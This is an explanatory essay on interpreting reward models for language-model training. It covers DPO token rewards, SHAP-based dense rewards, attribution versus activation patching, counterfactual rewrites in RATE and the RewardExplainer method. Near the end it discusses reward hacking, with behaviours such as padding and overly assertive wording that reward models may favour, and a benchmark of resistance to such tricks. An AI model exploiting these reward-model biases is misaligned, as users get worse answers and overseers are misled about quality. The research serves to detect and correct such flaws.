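Rescaling is a different matter. Developers usually penalise the language model for straying from a reference model, typically the version from before this stage of training. Under the standard form of this penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

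(reference probability) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, β is 1 and one answer leads by 1 point, the best policy chooses it 73% of the time. Doubling all the scores raises this to 88%, while adding 100 to both changes nothing. Positive rescaling was harmless in the gridworlds, but it isn't here.

The offset can mislead anyone who averages scores across prompts. Suppose the offset alone makes tax answers score 6 points higher than cooking answers. Suppose also that 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones are about tax, and the rest are about cooking. Long answers will then score 3.6 points higher on average, even if length has no effect on the score.

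### Splitting the score among tokens

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs directly. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the resulting model still implies a reward for every token. They treat the text so far as the state s and the next token as the action a. If π* is the best policy for a token reward r, and π_ref is the reference model, then

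β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s') − V*(s).

V* is the best value achievable from a state, including the penalty, and it is zero once the answer ends. The left side is DPO's token reward, which therefore equals r shaped by the potential V*, much like a fully trained AIRL reward. Over a whole answer, the shaping terms sum to −V*(s₀), which cancels in the preference formula because it depends only on the prompt. Preference data therefore determine the token rewards only up to potential shaping.

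*RED* (2024) splits the reward model's score for an answer among the answer's tokens. Each token's reward is the amount by which it raises the score of the unfinished answer. Any other split would also work, provided that the total stays equivalent to the original score.

This freedom is unusually large for text, because an unfinished text can arise in only one way, token by token. One can therefore write any change to the token rewards as Φ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the sum of the changes up to s. (Language-model training usually has no discounting, so γ is 1.) For example, a bonus of 1 for every exclamation mark has this form, with Φ(s) as the number of exclamation marks so far. The only part of the definition that rules anything out in this setting is the end condition, which requires Φ to be the same at the end of every answer to a prompt. The exclamation-mark bonus is harmful, and it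 fails this condition because answers can contain different numbers of exclamation marks.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate DPO's token rewards with a summary of a post about a job offer. They changed a salary of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. Both errors stood out in the token rewards, which stayed about the same elsewhere. This is one hand-picked example from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but it suggests that the way DPO divides reward among tokens could help people find mistakes. The example doesn't show that the preference data penalise those particular tokens, because a reward with the whole penalty on the last token would fit the data equally well.

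The level of the DPO reward is also easy to misread. When developers first fine-tune on the preferred answers, as is common, DPO tends to lower the rewards of both preferred and rejected answers while widening the gap between them. Someone who tracked only the preferred answers' rewards would think training was failing.

### Attributions that add up to the score

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang et al., 2025) uses explanation methods to split a reward model's score among the words in a text. In its worked example, a reward model gives "I like apples" a score of 2.1. The SHAP method masks every combination of the words, records the scores and averages how much each word adds. This gives the three words 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17, which sum to 2.1 after rounding.

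Koo and colleagues claim that all additive attributions of this kind are potential shaping and so preserve the optimal policy. Their proof defines the potential of an unfinished text as a weight w times the sum of its tokens' attributions. Each new token then adds w times its own attribution. This has the form Φ(s') − Φ(s), but so did the bonus for exclamation marks, so the form alone is not enough. At the end of the answer, the potential is w times the score, minus a baseline for the fully masked text. Better answers therefore have a higher final potential, which violates the end condition, so the proof fails.

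The potential isn't a function of the state either. SHAP computes the attributions from the finished text, so the potential of "I like" depends on which word comes next.

Adding the weighted attributions to the original reward can still preserve the ranking of answers, because the attributions sum to the score. With a weight w of 0.5 and a baseline of zero, scores of 2 and 5 become 3 and 7.5. Real shaping would have added the same amount to both, but this bonus multiplies every score by 1.5. That has the same effect as cutting β by a third, so the best policy moves further from the reference model.

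This fix works only under two conditions that the proof doesn't establish. First, the attributions must sum exactly to the score. SHAP guarantees this, but LIME, the other method Koo and colleagues use, only approximates it. Second, the baseline must be the same for all answers to a prompt. If the reward model scores thirty masks differently from three, the baseline varies with answer length, which introduces a preference about length.

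The rewards Koo and colleagues use in their experiments are safer than the ones in the proof. They use the softmax function to convert the attributions into positive shares that sum to 1, then divide part of the score among the tokens according to these shares. If the rest of the score stays on the last token, as in the original reward, the total equals the original score and the best policy doesn't change, even with the penalty.

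But these token rewards can badly mislead a person. Suppose three tokens have attributions of −0.3, −0.6 and −1.2, for a score of −2.1. The softmax gives them shares of 47%, 34% and 19%. Multiplying these shares by the score gives rewards of −0.98, −0.72 and −0.40, so the token that lowered the score most gets the smallest penalty, and anyone reading the rewards would blame the wrong token.

### Where in the network the score arises

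*reward-lens* looks inside the network at the end of the answer instead of analysing individual tokens. A reward model of this type computes its score as w·h + b, where h is the network's final list of internal values and w and b are fixed. Every layer adds to h, so the score can be split exactly into one contribution per component, which is called attribution. The alternative, activation patching, copies one component's values from the run on the rejected answer into the run on the preferred answer and records how the score changes.

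The April 2026 paper on the library applied both to two open 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. It used about 695 answer pairs per model, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. According to attribution, the score arises mostly at the end of the network. In both models, the last feed-forward component was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness.

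Patching gave different results from attribution. On one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the three largest attributions (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points) were all in the last three layers, while the three largest patching effects (30.3, 11.5 and 6.1 points) were all in the first two. Across the 64 components, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

This is the paper's main result, but it comes from only one pair per category in each model, or six comparisons in all. The number is probably small because a full patching run takes about half an hour per pair. The patching effects are also suspiciously large. Skywork's scores for the two answers in a helpfulness pair typically differ by 6.4 points, so a swap that causes a 30-point drop has probably disrupted the network's computation instead of just transferring the preference. The paper acknowledges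 that patching can push a network into unnatural states. The disagreement is a good reason not to treat attributions as causes, but it doesn't establish that patching gives the correct answer.

A prompt-dependent offset would not affect the difference between two answers' scores, which most of the library's tools use, but it would affect the attribution of a single answer. The experiments patched components by swapping their values, which leaves the offset in place if a component contributes the same offset to both answers. The library can also replace a component's values with zeros, and then a component that contributes only an offset would look important.

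The library's concept directions show another kind of noise. For each concept, such as confidence, the library finds a direction in the network's internal values that separates texts with the concept from texts without it. It then adds that direction to the values and measures the change in score. In Skywork, the confidence direction raised the score by 0.77 per unit and the hedging direction raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so both directions may contain something else, perhaps general writing quality.

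### When a rewrite changes more than intended

Another way to find out what a reward model rewards is to change one attribute of an answer and compare the scores of the two versions. Both versions answer the same prompt, so any offset that depends only on the prompt cancels. But language models do most of the rewriting, and they usually change other attributes too, even when instructed to change only one. These unintended changes add noise to the comparison that is not in the reward itself.

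In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to rewrite a film review full of typing errors so that it no longer began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the errors, and the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. This comparison alone would suggest that the reward model penalises an initial vowel by 2 points.

RATE corrects for this by rewriting the answer twice. The second rewrite restores the initial vowel but leaves the spelling corrected, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites with each other gives the right effect, zero. Reber and colleagues prove that the average of such comparisons is correct under two assumptions:

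- The unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.
- Their effect on the score simply adds to the effects of the attribute and of everything the rewrite leaves unchanged.

The first assumption is plausible for spelling but less so for helpfulness. A rewriter may well add length and polish when making an answer more helpful but not when making it less helpful. RATE would then count this difference as part of the effect of helpfulness.

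Reber and colleagues tested RATE by taking reviews that began with a vowel and putting typing errors into more and more of their words. RATE's estimate of the opening vowel's effect stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite and naive estimates became increasingly negative. The naive estimate compares average scores with and without the attribute. In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The naive estimate of length's effect was large, while RATE's again stayed near zero.

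On several leading reward models, the naive method also gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Differences in offset could explain part of that artefact in data sets with many prompts. Reber and colleagues report RATE's results as multiples of a standard deviation. If that standard deviation covers answers to many prompts, large differences in offset inflate it and make every effect look smaller.

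RATE also averages out irregular errors in the reward model. If every score contained an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, an estimate from 25,000 reviews would be accurate to about 0.01. But because RATE gives only an average, an attribute that raises the score for some prompts and lowers it for others can have an estimated effect of zero.

### Explanations that must survive a test

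*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) uses a language model to explain a reward model's scores without starting from a fixed list of attributes. This explainer is given a prompt, two answers and which answer the reward model scored higher, and it describes in words what the reward model may have rewarded. To test each description, another language model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, whose score should rise (the ADD test), and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, whose score should fall (the REMOVE test). He and colleagues then train the explainer with DPO to favour descriptions that pass both tests.

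The evaluation used 300 new answer pairs for each of three reward models, with three descriptions per pair. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed both tests. It compares the smallest explainer, which has 4 billion parameters, with GPT-4o and a 2024 method by Jiang and colleagues that rewrites answers along predefined attributes.

| Reward model | Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Explainer before DPO | Explainer after DPO |
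|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-V2 | 23.1 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 42.9 |

Training on test results clearly helps, but more than half of the descriptions still failed at least one test. The prompt's offset doesn't affect these figures, because every comparison is within one prompt. Rescaling doesn't affect them either, because only the direction of each change counts.

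Noise is a more serious problem because the answers in each pair are ranked by score. If part of the gap between two answers is noise, the winner's score is too high on average and the loser's is too low. A rewrite that replaces the old noise with new noise will then tend to raise the loser's score and lower the winner's, which the two tests count as success. In the extreme case, the two scores differ only by independent noise, and every rewrite gets new independent noise. A meaningless description would then pass each test two times in three, and both tests 42% of the time.

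Real rewrites keep most of the text, and so probably most of the noise, which means the true chance level should be lower. The comparison methods' scores of below 42% support this, although they may also be low because the procedure rejects some descriptions before rewriting. Researchers could measure the chance level by having the rewriter make an unrelated edit of similar size. Until someone does that, the differences between columns are more informative than the percentages.

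Unintended improvements can instead make a correct description fail, because the verification compares each rewrite with the original answer and omits RATE's second rewrite. If every rewrite adds 2 points of polish and the behaviour itself is worth 1 point, adding the behaviour raises the score by 3, but removing it also raises the score, by 1, so the description fails. A description passes both tests only if the behaviour's effect is larger than that of the polish. This protects against false alarms from polish but misses small preferences. Descriptions passed the ADD test more often than the REMOVE test in 21 of the 24 combinations of method and reward model. One would expect this if rewrites tend to improve the text, but adding a behaviour may simply be easier than removing it.

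As a precaution, He and colleagues gave the rewriter the exact passages that show the behaviour and told it to preserve everything else, including errors. They also used different rewriting models for training and evaluation, so that the explainer couldn't benefit from the quirks of only one. Both models came from OpenAI, however, and may share quirks.

### Planting a preference

Reber and colleagues tested RATE by planting a correlation in the evaluation data. They knew the right answer was roughly zero in each test, so a method that always returned zero would have passed. This checks for false alarms. Testing for misses requires planting a preference in the reward model and seeing whether a method finds it.

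The simplest version adds a known term to the output of an existing reward model, such as 1 point for every answer that contains a numbered list. For RATE, this would mostly test the rewriter, because the estimated effect of lists must rise by exactly 1 if the rewriter always succeeds in adding and removing them. It would be a harder test for RewardExplainer, which has to identify numbered lists as a relevant feature without being prompted. The same set-up could also add a random offset for each prompt, which should leave the explanations unchanged, or increasing amounts of independent noise for each answer.

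Adding a term to the reward wouldn't test *reward-lens*, because the network's internal values would stay the same. Researchers would have to train the preference into the network instead. The library's paper proposes, as future work, a related experiment for its "distortion index", which is meant to predict which aspects of quality a language model will learn to neglect. Researchers would deliberately leave one aspect out of the evaluation, train a language model on the resulting reward, and check whether that aspect deteriorates.

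He and colleagues did nearly the reverse by trying to remove preferences that their explainer had found. From 50 answer pairs scored by RM-Mistral, they identified six suspicious behaviours, including padding, overly assertive wording and restating the user's situation. They inserted these behaviours into answers that people had rejected, and retrained three reward models to keep scoring the preferred answers higher. As a control, they retrained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The figures are overall scores on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficial tricks.

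| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-V2 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The targeted data did better each time, so the descriptions were probably at least partly accurate. But ordinary data alone produced more than half of every gain, and the advantage of targeted data for Skywork-V2 was only 0.4 points. Running the explainer again on the retrained models would be a more direct check, since the six behaviours should appear less often in its new descriptions.
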